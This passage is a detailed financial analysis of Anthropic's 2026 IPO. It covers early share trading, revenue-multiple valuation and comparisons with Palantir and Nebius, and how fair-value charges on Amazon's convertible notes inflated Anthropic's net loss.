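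The underwriters' option, known in the trade as the "greenshoe", also affected early trading. Underwriters usually sell 15% more shares than the company has issued, so they owe the extra shares to their customers. If the price falls below the IPO price, they can buy those shares on the market, which supports the price. If the price rises, they buy them from the company through the option. Anthropic's underwriters had used the whole option by 20 November, the second day of trading. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) points out, they then had no extra shares left to buy on the market if the price fell.

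Index funds, which buy whatever shares are in an index, were a likely source of new demand. The index company MSCI scheduled Anthropic to join its global standard indexes at the close of 30 November. Dina cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that these funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. Their purchases are weak evidence of what the company is worth, because index funds buy regardless of price.

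### The share price and the fall in AI stocks

The shares dropped from their opening price of $111.50 to around $97 within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed the next day at $88.30 and fell below the IPO price for the first time on 24 November. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, gives a low of $75.61 that day and a close of $81.91. The low was 34% below the peak of $115 five days earlier.

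The fund manager Peter Andersen told Reuters that the IPO was probably overpriced, like most, and that "it is now the real price discovery". His remark fits the opening price better than the $83 IPO price. Banks usually set an IPO price somewhat below what they expect the shares to trade at, which is why Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) calls a fall below it a negative signal. But Dina notes that Facebook's shares also fell below their IPO price on the second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after about a month.

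Anthropic had also listed in a falling market, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, thought the timing could hardly have been worse. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November to 24,315, about 12% below its October record. Investors doubted that the heavy spending on AI would pay off. Democrats had just won control of Congress, some of them after campaigning against data centres, and a week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his personal conduct.

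*Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading. A 17% gain was a strong result on a day when the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3%. Anthropic did not always move with other AI stocks afterwards. It did not join a rally on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang, and it fell sharply the next day for no clear reason.

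The shares rose 11% on 4 December, back to $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The previous close must have been about $82.80, slightly below the IPO price. The wider market fell that day, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) put the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187, almost exactly its level after the drop a month earlier. At $91.88 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.23 trillion on the basic count and $1.67 trillion fully diluted. Investors who bought at the IPO price were up 11%, while those who bought at the open were down 18%.

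The market fall may explain much of the gap between the $2 trillion forecast and the IPO price. The fully diluted value at $83 was a quarter below $2 trillion, and an index of chip stocks also lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. But investors had learned more about Anthropic by then, including its slower third-quarter growth and the size of its computing contracts. In Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), Swissquote Bank analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya described the lower range as a reassessment in a harder market, with more attention to Anthropic's spending commitments and less to revenue growth alone. The share price doesn't show how much the market fall and the news about Anthropic each contributed, because both reached investors within the same few weeks.

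## The revenue multiple and what it can show

A revenue multiple is a company's value divided by a year of its revenue. A company worth $50 billion with sales of $5 billion a year has a multiple of 10. Multiples let investors compare companies of different sizes. Investors in established companies usually divide by earnings, but that ratio is not useful when a company has little or no profit. Wang (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that bankers and investors were therefore using revenue for Anthropic, as they commonly do for fast-growing software companies.

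The figure of 43 comes from Dina, who divided the backers' $2 trillion by the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic had published in May. Other measures of revenue give very different answers at the same price:

| Revenue used | Amount | Multiple at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | 436 |
| Recognised revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 57 |
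| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | 43 |
| Run rate, July 2026 | $65 billion | 31 |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | $67.8 billion | 29 |
| Run rate, November 2026 | $81 billion | 25 |
| Run rate that backers expected for the end of 2026 | $100–120 billion | 17–20 |
| Anthropic's forecast for 2028 | $190–200 billion | 10–11 |

The multiple of 436 is accurate but is little help in judging the price, because the 2025 accounts were so out of date by August. The multiples at the bottom of the table use revenue that Anthropic had not earned yet. The most useful multiple for August is 31, which uses the $65 billion run rate. That run rate became public on 17 August, four days after Dina's article, so the multiple of 43 was out of date within a week.

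Bankers were applying multiples to an even later forecast, for 2028. Wang calls this unusual, although backers of the chipmaker Cerebras had also cited 2028 revenue before its IPO, and SpaceX's projections ran to 2029. A multiple of 10 sounds cheap partly because it ignores how long investors must wait for the revenue. An investor who wants 10% a year needs $2 trillion to become $2.42 trillion after two years, which is 12 to 13 times the forecast revenue for 2028.

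The value on top of the fraction can also vary. Professionals often use enterprise value, which is the value of the shares plus debt minus cash, because a buyer of the whole company would also get its cash. For most companies the difference is modest, but Anthropic had $114 billion in cash before the IPO, according to *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), and the share sales added about $118 billion. Subtracting both from the fully diluted value of $1.51 trillion at the IPO price leaves roughly $1.28 trillion, before adding any debt. The multiples below use the value of the shares, as the August reports did.

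### The multiple in May, August and November

At the Series H round in May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or 20.5 times its revenue run rate of $47 billion. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) compared this with SpaceX's multiple of more than 90 and cited the economist Noah Smith, who thought Anthropic's valuation was relatively conservative.

That comparison appears to mix two kinds of revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculates a multiple of 94.5 for SpaceX at its IPO by dividing $1.765 trillion by its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Anthropic's multiple of 20.5 is based on a run rate from May 2026. On 2025 revenue, Anthropic's multiple at the Series H was 210, more than twice SpaceX's. A run rate is the better measure for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but a fair comparison would also use a run rate for SpaceX.

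The $2 trillion valuation expected in August was about twice the Series H valuation, so the multiple of the May run rate also roughly doubled. At an unchanged multiple of 20.5, Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion once its run rate reached $98 billion, close to the bottom of the backers' forecast for December. The reporting does not show that the backers calculated their price this way, but that price required no increase in the multiple if new shareholders were willing to pay in October for the run rate forecast for December.

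Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket had similar expectations. AllMind reports that in early September, they put the chance of a first-day value of at least $2 trillion at about 60%.

The IPO price can be put on the same basis as the 20.5 and the 43, using the fully diluted value and the latest published run rate:

$1.51 trillion ÷ $81 billion = 18.6

New shareholders therefore paid a slightly lower multiple than the Series H investors had. The multiple fell from 43 partly because the value was a quarter below $2 trillion, but mainly because the run rate grew from $47 billion to $81 billion. A lower multiple would be expected after the third-quarter slowdown, but some investors still found it too high. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, as saying that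 the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

### What determines a justified multiple

Shareholders get value from the cash a company can pay them, so a justified revenue multiple depends on how much of each dollar of revenue reaches them as cash, and when. Damodaran groups the contents of Anthropic's prospectus under four inputs to value: revenue growth, profitability, reinvestment and risk. A short formula combines all four for a company that grows at a steady rate forever.

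Let *R* be next year's revenue and *m* the profit margin after tax. The company reinvests a share *b* of its profit, for example in equipment, and the rest is free for shareholders:

Cash = R × m × (1 − b)

This cash grows at a rate *g* every year. Investors discount it at a rate *r*, the yearly return they require for waiting and for taking risk. As long as *r* is larger than *g*, the endless series of payments has a finite sum:

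Value = Cash ÷ (1 + r) + Cash × (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)² + … = Cash ÷ (r − g)

Dividing by revenue gives the multiple:

Justified multiple = m × (1 − b) ÷ (r − g)

If a company has a 20% margin, reinvests 40% of its profit, grows 4% a year and has a discount rate of 10%, its justified multiple is 0.12 ÷ 0.06, or 2. With the same growth and discount rate, even a company whose shareholders received every dollar of revenue would have a justified multiple of less than 17. A multiple of 43 makes sense only for a company that will become much larger.

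Growth requires reinvestment, and *b* in the formula is the share of profit reinvested. The company in the example reinvests 40% of its profit to grow 4%, so its new investments earn 10%. To grow 6% at the same return, it would have to reinvest 60%. The multiple would then be 0.08 ÷ 0.04, which is still 2. Faster growth doesn't raise the multiple here because the investments earn only the 10% that shareholders require. If they earned 20%, growing 6% would take only 30% of profit, and the multiple would be 3.5.

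The formula doesn't work for Anthropic. At the company's third-quarter pace, *g* is about 360% a year, and subtracting that from a discount rate of 10% gives a negative number and a meaningless value. The formula also assumes steady growth, which is impossible at that pace. Four years of it would take revenue from $67.8 billion to about $30 trillion, close to the yearly output of the US economy. Finally, the formula treats margin and reinvestment as constant, but both change a great deal as a young company matures.

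A rough fix is to apply the formula only from the year in which growth settles down. Today's multiple is then the later multiple times the factor by which revenue has grown by then, discounted to the present. Any cash that shareholders have to put in before then is subtracted from the result.

Two invented companies show how much the eventual margin matters. Each has revenue of $10 billion, which grows 50% a year for five years to $76 billion and 4% a year after that. The discount rate is 10%, and both companies break even in cash during the first five years.

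| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue today | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Eventual profit margin | 30% | 10% |
| Share of profit reinvested | 20% | 40% |
| Multiple after five years | 4 | 1 |
| Value today | $196 billion | $49 billion |
| Justified multiple today | 19.6 | 4.9 |

An investor who looked only at revenue and growth could not tell A from B, yet A is worth four times as much. If B also has to raise $5 billion a year for chips while it is growing fast, its value drops to $30 billion and its multiple to 3.

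In May, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz wrote in *AI at Discount* (2026) that Anthropic could be growing into a high-margin software business or into "a capital-intensive utility", and that the market did not know which. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private markets, also regarded gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) as one of the main unknowns behind the $965 billion valuation.

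The prospectus supplied some of the missing evidence. Damodaran notes that computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. That brings Anthropic closer to Company A, but investors can't tell from it where the margin will settle, and in August the price depended almost entirely on that margin. According to Wang, Anthropic projected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of at least $10.9 billion, a margin of about 5%. At that rate, operating profit would be $2.2 billion a year, and $2 trillion was roughly 900 times that.

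### The comparison with Palantir and Nebius

The case for $2 trillion in August relied on other companies' share prices. Anthropic had no direct listed rival in the United States, so the Financial Times used two companies that investors regarded as beneficiaries of AI. Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, and Nebius, based in Amsterdam, rents out computing capacity for AI. Dina concluded from the comparison that $2 trillion was "not an outlier". Spelled out, the argument runs:

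1. Palantir and Nebius had traded at about 55 times revenue during the year.
2. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than theirs.
3. A company that grows faster deserves at least as high a multiple.
4. A price of 43 times revenue was therefore modest for Anthropic.

The backer who used a multiple of 30 to reach a $3 trillion valuation made a similar argument based only on growth of 800% a year. But 800% growth from the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 gives $81 billion, and 30 times that is only $2.4 trillion.

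Wang's multiple of 53 for Palantir uses expected revenue for the whole of 2026, while the 43 for Anthropic uses a run rate from May. This mismatch doesn't hurt the argument, because using 2026 revenue for both companies would lower Anthropic's multiple. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a fourth quarter at the November run rate would add about $20 billion. On that total of roughly $53 billion, a price of $2 trillion is a multiple of 37. Counting shares the same way for both companies would lower Anthropic's multiple further, since the $2 trillion was probably a fully diluted value, while market values for listed companies usually count only existing shares.

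Anthropic was growing faster than Palantir. *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Palantir's third-quarter revenue had grown 96% in a year, its fastest growth ever, while Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold.

Nebius is a closer match. Its third-quarter revenue was up 571% from a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). From the first quarter to the second, Nebius grew about 47% and Anthropic 144%. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed to 47%, while EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026) reported 68% for Nebius. Anthropic was growing faster than both companies when the backers said so, but by the time of the IPO it was growing faster than Nebius only year over year.

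A multiple also goes out of date quickly when revenue grows this fast. A value of 55 times Nebius's annualised second-quarter revenue is only 33 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than seven times Palantir's and 17 times that of Nebius. Investors pay the multiple for future growth, and a large company needs far more new customers to grow by the same percentage. Palantir expects about $8.5 billion in revenue for 2026, so growing tenfold would take it to $85 billion. The same growth would take Anthropic to more than $500 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes growth of over 100% a year as extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue. Anthropic had grown much faster than that, which is a reason to expect more growth than usual from it, but there are few earlier cases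 to show how long such growth lasts.

**Margins and computing costs.** Palantir builds software around AI models and does not have to train a leading one. It is also solidly profitable. Gerut gives third-quarter earnings of 44 cents a share under both standard accounting and Palantir's own adjusted measure, up from 18 cents under standard accounting a year earlier. Anthropic spent nearly half its revenue on computing even in its best quarter. Palantir looks much more like the invented company A, and nobody yet knows which of the invented companies Anthropic will resemble.

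Nebius needs a great deal of computing equipment, but it makes money differently from Anthropic. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) separates the companies that build data centres from those that sell AI products, because the builders collect rent and AI developers such as Anthropic pay it. A rise in the price of computing power would therefore help a company like Nebius and hurt Anthropic, so a high valuation for Nebius is not evidence that Anthropic is cheap.

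The two also account for chips differently. Anthropic mostly leases its computing power, so the payments reduce its operating profit. Nebius buys equipment and reports an adjusted profit before depreciation, the yearly charge for the ageing and wear of its assets. On that measure it made $466 million in the third quarter, 47% of revenue. But it expects to invest about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.96 billion. Its share price must largely reflect data centres that do not earn anything yet, so its multiple of current revenue is very high for a reason that has little to do with Anthropic.

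**Growth and multiples.** Investors do not reliably pay more for faster growth. In August Tunguz (2026) compared Harvey, Legora and Sierra, three private AI companies that had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within nine months of one another. Their valuations were 50, 56 and 100 times revenue, and the fastest-growing company was near the bottom of that range. Tunguz thought a company's position in its category explained the premium better than growth did. Three companies are a tiny sample, but listed companies show the same pattern. Wang reports that SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times expected 2026 revenue, and Tunguz's May article put Cloudflare's expected growth at only 29%.

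Anthropic itself was an exception to the rule before the backers used it. Tunguz estimated in May that Anthropic traded at 17 times the next year's revenue and Palantir at 49 times, although Anthropic was growing nearly three times as fast. He attributed the discount to Anthropic's need for capital, its uncertain profitability, its uneven growth and the risk of political intervention. His rough estimate put revenue for the previous twelve months at $20 billion, but the accounts show about $9 billion for the twelve months to the end of March, so he understated Anthropic's growth. The discount is therefore more striking, which suggests that investors cared a good deal about the other differences between the companies.

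Even a perfect match with Palantir would show only that the two companies were priced alike, not that either was priced fairly. Gerut puts Palantir's value at $430 billion, about 50 times its expected revenue for 2026. If Palantir kept half of that revenue as profit, a very high margin, its shares would still cost about 100 times a year's earnings. Buyers at such prices need years of excellent results, and good ones may disappoint them. AllMind notes that Palantir's shares fell 11% in a day in February after the company reported 70% growth. In November they fell 3.6% in after-hours trading following its best quarter ever.

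Using SpaceX as a reference is also a problem because it had listed only in June, at a price that depended on projections several years ahead too. If bankers price each new listing by the last one, any mistake in the earlier price carries over.

The comparison is more useful for predicting what people will pay than for showing what a company is worth. In August it was reasonable to think that investors who paid 53 times revenue for Palantir might pay 37 or 43 times for Anthropic, but the IPO price valued Anthropic at only about 28 times its likely 2026 revenue, compared with 50 times for Palantir.

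### Dean Baker's objection

The economist Dean Baker rejected the revenue-multiple method a week before the IPO in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street* (Baker, 2026), a response to an online calculator from the Financial Times. Readers entered a target revenue for Anthropic and a multiple, and the calculator displayed the company's value with no input for costs.

Baker supposed that Anthropic would have costs of $300 billion a year. He then entered the same amount as revenue in the calculator, with a multiple of 5, which was towards the lower end of the range for the companies shown. The calculator gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion for a company with no profit. He compared this to an old joke about a man who buys apples for 10 cents, sells them for 5 and plans to make up the difference on volume.

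The usual reply is that a revenue multiple already includes an assumption about costs. As Tunguz puts it, "Revenue multiples assume future profitability." Under the steady-growth formula, with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 4%, a multiple of 5 is justified if 30% of revenue becomes free cash. On revenue of $300 billion, that is $90 billion a year. A company that will never earn more than its costs deserves a multiple of zero, so Baker's example applies a profitable company's multiple to a company that has no profits.

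This answers the claim that the method values losses at $1.5 trillion, but the calculator is still flawed because it let readers choose a multiple without showing them what margin they were assuming. Few people who entered a 5 would have known that they were forecasting $90 billion a year in cash. The $300 billion in costs is a round number Baker chose, but his worry does not depend on the exact amount.

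His objection is stronger when a large part of the costs is fixed. Suppose the $300 billion is due however much Anthropic sells:

| Revenue | Value at a multiple of 5 | Profit before tax | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $1.5 trillion | $0 | 0% |
| $350 billion | $1.75 trillion | $50 billion | 14% |
| $400 billion | $2 trillion | $100 billion | 25% |

The calculated value rises by a third from the top row to the bottom, while profit rises from zero to $100 billion. No single multiple can be right for all three rows, because each has a different margin. Anthropic has signed long-term contracts for computing power. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026), two economists who read the prospectus, write that these commitments are a large part of what makes $2 trillion hard to justify. A revenue multiple shows less about a company's profits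 when the company has fixed more of its future costs in advance.

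## Why the net loss was so much larger than the operating loss

Anthropic's net loss of nearly $42 billion in 2025 is a poor guide to its costs, because only $8.06 billion of it came from running the business. The other $34 billion or so was a fair-value charge, an accounting loss that a company records when financing that can convert into its shares becomes more valuable.

The gap was smaller in 2024. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives an operating loss of $2.98 billion for that year, when the net loss was about $8.3 billion.

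### Amazon's convertible notes

Most of the charge came from loans. Amazon's accounts show that it put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Some of these notes later became preferred stock, which has priority over common stock if the company fails or is bought. Notes with a principal of $6.2 billion remained. *Adding it Up* also reports that by the end of September 2026 Amazon held all the convertible notes Anthropic still owed.

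Convertible notes suit a young company whose value is hard to agree on. The lender can ask for repayment if the company does badly, or take shares at a price close to the old, low valuation if it does well. Amazon's $6.2 billion converts into 1.84 billion non-voting Class N shares at about $3.37 each. Investors in the Series H round in May 2026 paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later split, and buyers in the IPO paid $83.

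### How a rise in value becomes a loss

A company records nothing when the price of its ordinary shares rises, because it does not owe its shareholders any particular sum. A convertible note, however, is a debt until it converts. US accounting rules let a company keep a simple loan on its books at roughly the amount it borrowed, but the treatment can differ when the lender may take shares instead. Depending on the terms, the company has to value the right to convert separately, or it may choose to carry the whole note at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for it. It must then update that estimate for every set of accounts. Anthropic carries Amazon's notes as a liability at fair value.

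The loss comes about in four steps:

1. The company's value rises, for example because investors pay more for its shares in a new funding round.
2. The shares that the lender can claim are now worth more, so the note is worth more too.
3. The company's liabilities increase by that amount, while its assets stay the same.
4. Equity, which is assets minus liabilities, falls, and the company reports the fall as a loss.

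A hypothetical company is worth $100 billion, with 10 billion shares at $10 each, including 1 billion that a lender can claim in exchange for $10 billion of notes. A year later, the company is worth $400 billion.

| | When it issues the notes | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Share price | $10 | $40 |
| Value of the notes (1 billion shares) | $10 billion | $40 billion |
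| Value of the other 9 billion shares | $90 billion | $360 billion |

The company records a charge of $30 billion. If it also had an operating loss of $2 billion, its net loss for the year is $32 billion, even though the charge cost it no cash and its other shareholders are $270 billion richer. When the lender converts, the company cancels the $40 billion liability and issues the shares. Its equity goes up by $40 billion, but it can't report that as a profit, so the loss stays in its history. (The example ignores interest. It also treats the notes as worth exactly as much as the shares, although a right to ask for the money back is worth a little extra.)

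Anthropic's valuation rose in much the same way, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. OpenAI had a similar gap in 2025. Its operations lost $20.92 billion, but its net loss was almost three times as large, at $60.4 billion, according to figures that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified.

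### The losses of 2026

Anthropic's valuation and the charges both rose faster in 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) first reported the charges on 21 October, from a draft of the prospectus. The public filings confirmed the loss. The last column of the table is the net loss minus the two columns before it.

| Period | Net loss | Fair-value charges | Operating loss | Remainder |
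|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $42 billion | about $34 billion | $8.06 billion | close to zero |
| January to June 2026 | $80.75 billion | $72.39 billion | $0.69 billion | $7.67 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $23.29 billion | $21.94 billion | $0.57 billion | $0.79 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $104.04 billion | $94.32 billion | $1.26 billion | $8.46 billion |

*Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) gives the first-half figures, and Sacra gives the later ones. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) rounds the nine-month charge to $94 billion and describes it as an adjustment "related to financing agreements".

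The rise in the value of Amazon's notes accounts for nearly all of the third-quarter charge. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows an $80.7 billion half-year loss* (Mark, 2026) puts the notes' value at $108.6 billion on 30 June. It is a market blog post and not a strong source, but two calculations support its figure. Dividing the figure by 1.84 billion shares gives $59.01 a share, almost exactly the Series H price. Adding the third-quarter charge to it gives $130.5 billion, the 30 September value that Cape Fear Advisors found in the filing.

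The remaining $7.67 billion is harder to explain. Rounding cannot account for it, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) gives the exact net loss for the first half, $80.748 billion. Interest on Amazon's notes cannot account for it either, because the principal is only $6.2 billion and interest would have continued at a similar rate in the third quarter, when the remainder was a tenth as large.

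About half of the third quarter's $0.79 billion appears to be tax. Sirois (2026), in *Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss*, puts the items below the operating line at $22.328 billion for that quarter, which is $396 million less than the full difference between the operating loss and the net loss. Income tax usually comes after such a subtotal.

The $7.67 billion was therefore probably a one-off cost of the first half. Anthropic agreed to several large financing deals that spring. A company that gives an investor something worth more than the cash it receives, such as a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, may have to record the difference as a loss immediately. Such a loss would fit the timing, but this explanation is a guess because press accounts of the filing do not identify the item.

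The same $7.67 billion is behind a disagreement about how much the business was losing. Damodaran gives an "operating loss" of over $8 billion for the first half, after correcting for non-cash and one-time charges. The operating loss in the prospectus was $693 million. His number matches the net loss minus the fair-value charge:

$80.75 billion − $72.39 billion = $8.36 billion

He evidently removed one item from the net loss and treated the rest as operating loss. The prospectus's operating loss of $693 million is the right figure for judging the business. It is 4% of the half-year's revenue, while his $8.36 billion is 51%, so the choice between them makes a large difference to a forecast. Mawson also cites an analysis by the research company Kepler, which found operating income of $974 million in the second quarter. The first quarter's operating loss must therefore have been about $1.67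 billion.

### The gains at Amazon

When the value of a liability that Anthropic owes Amazon rises, Anthropic records a loss and Amazon records a gain. Cape Fear Advisors wrote in the summer, before the prospectus was public, that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge." It gave the example of a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon had recorded in the first quarter, mainly on its preferred stock in Anthropic.

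For preferred stock, though, the rule does not hold. Amazon owned both notes and preferred stock, and the accounts of the two companies treat them differently:

| | Amazon's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred stock | gain in net income | no charge |
| Convertible notes | gain outside net income | charge in the net loss |

AllMind quotes Amazon's second-quarter report, which shows upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion to the preferred stock. These adjustments made up most of the non-operating income that lifted Amazon's profit that quarter. Anthropic had no matching charge, since a company doesn't book a loss when its own shares rise. The notes did cause charges at Anthropic, but Amazon records its gains on them in "other comprehensive income", which doesn't count towards net profit. The widely reported profit at Amazon and loss at Anthropic therefore came from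 different securities.

The two companies can also record changes in value at different times. Amazon revalues its Anthropic preferred stock only when a transaction sets a new price. There was no new funding round in the third quarter, so Amazon adjusted the stock's value by just $39 million, while Anthropic recorded its $21.9 billion charge on the notes. At the IPO price of $83, the shares that replaced Amazon's preferred stock were worth about $136 billion, $44 billion more than Amazon's accounts had shown at the end of September.

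Anthropic and Amazon disagreed even about the value of the notes. On 30 September, Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion, or about $70.91 a share, and Amazon carried them at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 a share. Some difference is normal because the two sides measure from different positions, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a gap of $15.7 billion. Amazon's estimate would have raised Anthropic's third-quarter charge from $21.9 billion to about $37.6 billion. A charge of this kind depends a good deal on judgement until the company is listed.

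### Whether the charge is "only accounting"

Two investors who read the filings treat the charge as nearly irrelevant. Sirois, who owns shares and keeps buying more, points out that the loss came mostly from outside the business and that operations brought in $2.64 billion of cash in the third quarter. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable and writes that the half-year loss was "the stock going up forcing revaluing of notes".

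Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months in which it reported a net loss of $104 billion. Calling the company profitable is still a slight overstatement, because it had an operating loss in that period.

Amazon's notes were loans, and when Anthropic spent the money on computing power, the cost went into its operating loss. Some critics still accused Anthropic of hiding its expenses in the notes. Mark reprints a social media post that compares it to dot-com companies that paid suppliers and landlords in stock, but he grants that Anthropic discloses its operating costs separately.

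A newer financing deal is closer to what the critics describe. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent. The interest is normally 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to $1.56 billion of debt in five years. Anthropic still has to record the cost of the chips, but its cash flow will look better than if it had paid the rent in cash. The deal did not affect the figures up to September, because all the notes outstanding then were Amazon's.

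Amazon's notes do have a real cost to the other shareholders. Amazon lent $6.2 billion and can claim shares worth $152.8 billion at the IPO price, about 10% of the fully diluted total. Had the notes been a plain loan, the other shareholders would own that tenth of the company, and the company would owe Amazon $6.2 billion plus interest. Ignoring interest, each of their shares would be worth about $92 instead of $83.

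Anthropic probably couldn't have got a plain loan on good terms, though. It had hardly any revenue when Amazon first lent to it in 2023, and a lender with no claim on the shares would have wanted very high interest, if it had lent at all. The realistic alternative to the notes was to sell Amazon new shares at about $3.37 each. The other shareholders would still have given up the same tenth of the company, but Anthropic would not have recorded the $94 billion fair-value charge, which arose because Amazon's investment took the form of notes.

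The fully diluted value of $1.51 trillion at the IPO price already includes Amazon's 1.84 billion shares, so an investor who uses that share count and also subtracts the notes as debt would count them twice. A valuation that starts from the existing shares has to allow for the notes some other way. After the IPO, notes that had not yet converted represented 1.55 billion potential shares. They make up most of the roughly 2 billion shares that staff options and stock awards could not account for in the November valuations, so shares reserved for future staff awards explain little of that gap.

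Sirois is also reassured by Anthropic's equity, which rose from minus $127.6 billion at the end of June to plus $7.6 billion three months later. Profit doesn't explain the rise, because the company lost $23.3 billion in between, and neither do Amazon's notes, which were still a liability at the end of the period. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic reclassified its preferred stock as equity. Accounting rules can keep preferred stock outside equity while its holders have certain rights to get their money back, and those rights may have changed. If so, the rise is weak evidence of the company's ability to absorb losses. Its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments is better evidence.

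### The notes after the IPO

Before the IPO, Mowshowitz described the notes as "already de facto converted". This is a sound forecast of what Amazon will do, because each $3.37 of debt can be exchanged for a share that sells for more than $80. In the accounts, however, most of the notes are still debt. Cape Fear Advisors reports from the final prospectus that only 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares underlying the notes, or 16%, were issued at the IPO.

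The remaining notes could not convert right away because Amazon's agreement limits its ownership to 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive the limit. (The limit must be based on a wider share count than the existing shares, since Amazon already owned 14.6% of those after the offering.) These "rollover notes" convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit, and Anthropic repays any left at maturity in cash. Without the limit, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company.

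Anthropic therefore has to keep revaluing the rollover notes every quarter, now against a public share price. Each extra dollar in the quarter-end share price adds about $1.5 billion to the net loss. The table shows the estimated effect on the fourth quarter of 2026. The estimate assumes that each note is worth as much as the shares it can convert into, that Anthropic valued the converted part at $83, and that no more notes convert before the year ends.

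| Share price on 31 December | Effect on the fourth-quarter result |
|---|---|
| $60.00 | gain of about $13 billion |
| $70.91 (Anthropic's September estimate) | charge of about $4 billion |
| $83.00 (IPO price) | charge of about $22 billion |
| $91.88 (close on 4 December) | charge of about $36 billion |
| $100.00 | charge of about $49 billion |

If the business roughly broke even in the fourth quarter, the net loss for all of 2026 would be around $140 billion at the 4 December price. If the price fell to $60, shareholders would lose heavily, but Anthropic could report its first quarterly net profit of the year.

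This makes forecasts of earnings per share hard to use. Sirois cites seven analysts who on average expect a profit of $1.16 a share for the December quarter. On 13.4 billion shares, that is about $15.5 billion, far more than the business could plausibly earn on quarterly revenue of about $20 billion. Either the analysts expect a large gain on the notes or the figure is wrong.

The listing could also bring a separate expense for employees' stock awards. Many private companies grant restricted stock units that become shares only after the employee has worked for a set period and the company has listed or been sold. The company records no expense for them before a listing or sale, because neither may ever happen. When it lists, it records at once the expense for all the work already done, based on the shares' value when it granted each award.

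It is not clear how many of Anthropic's roughly 1.1 billion stock units depend on a listing. At least some awards did not, because its accounts already included some stock compensation before the IPO. In Sacra's figures, the adjusted operating result for the third quarter was about $3.1 billion above the reported one. Around $2 billion of that was for matching employees' donations to charity, and the remaining $1 billion or so was probably mostly stock compensation. Any expense for awards that do depend on a listing would increase the fourth quarter's operating loss, unlike the charges on Amazon's notes.

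## Operating costs and computing commitments

Even without the fair-value charges, Anthropic lost money in 2024, in 2025 and over the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of the cost of computing power. Dina reports that computing cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of the $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Computing alone cost more than that year's revenue of $4.59 billion.

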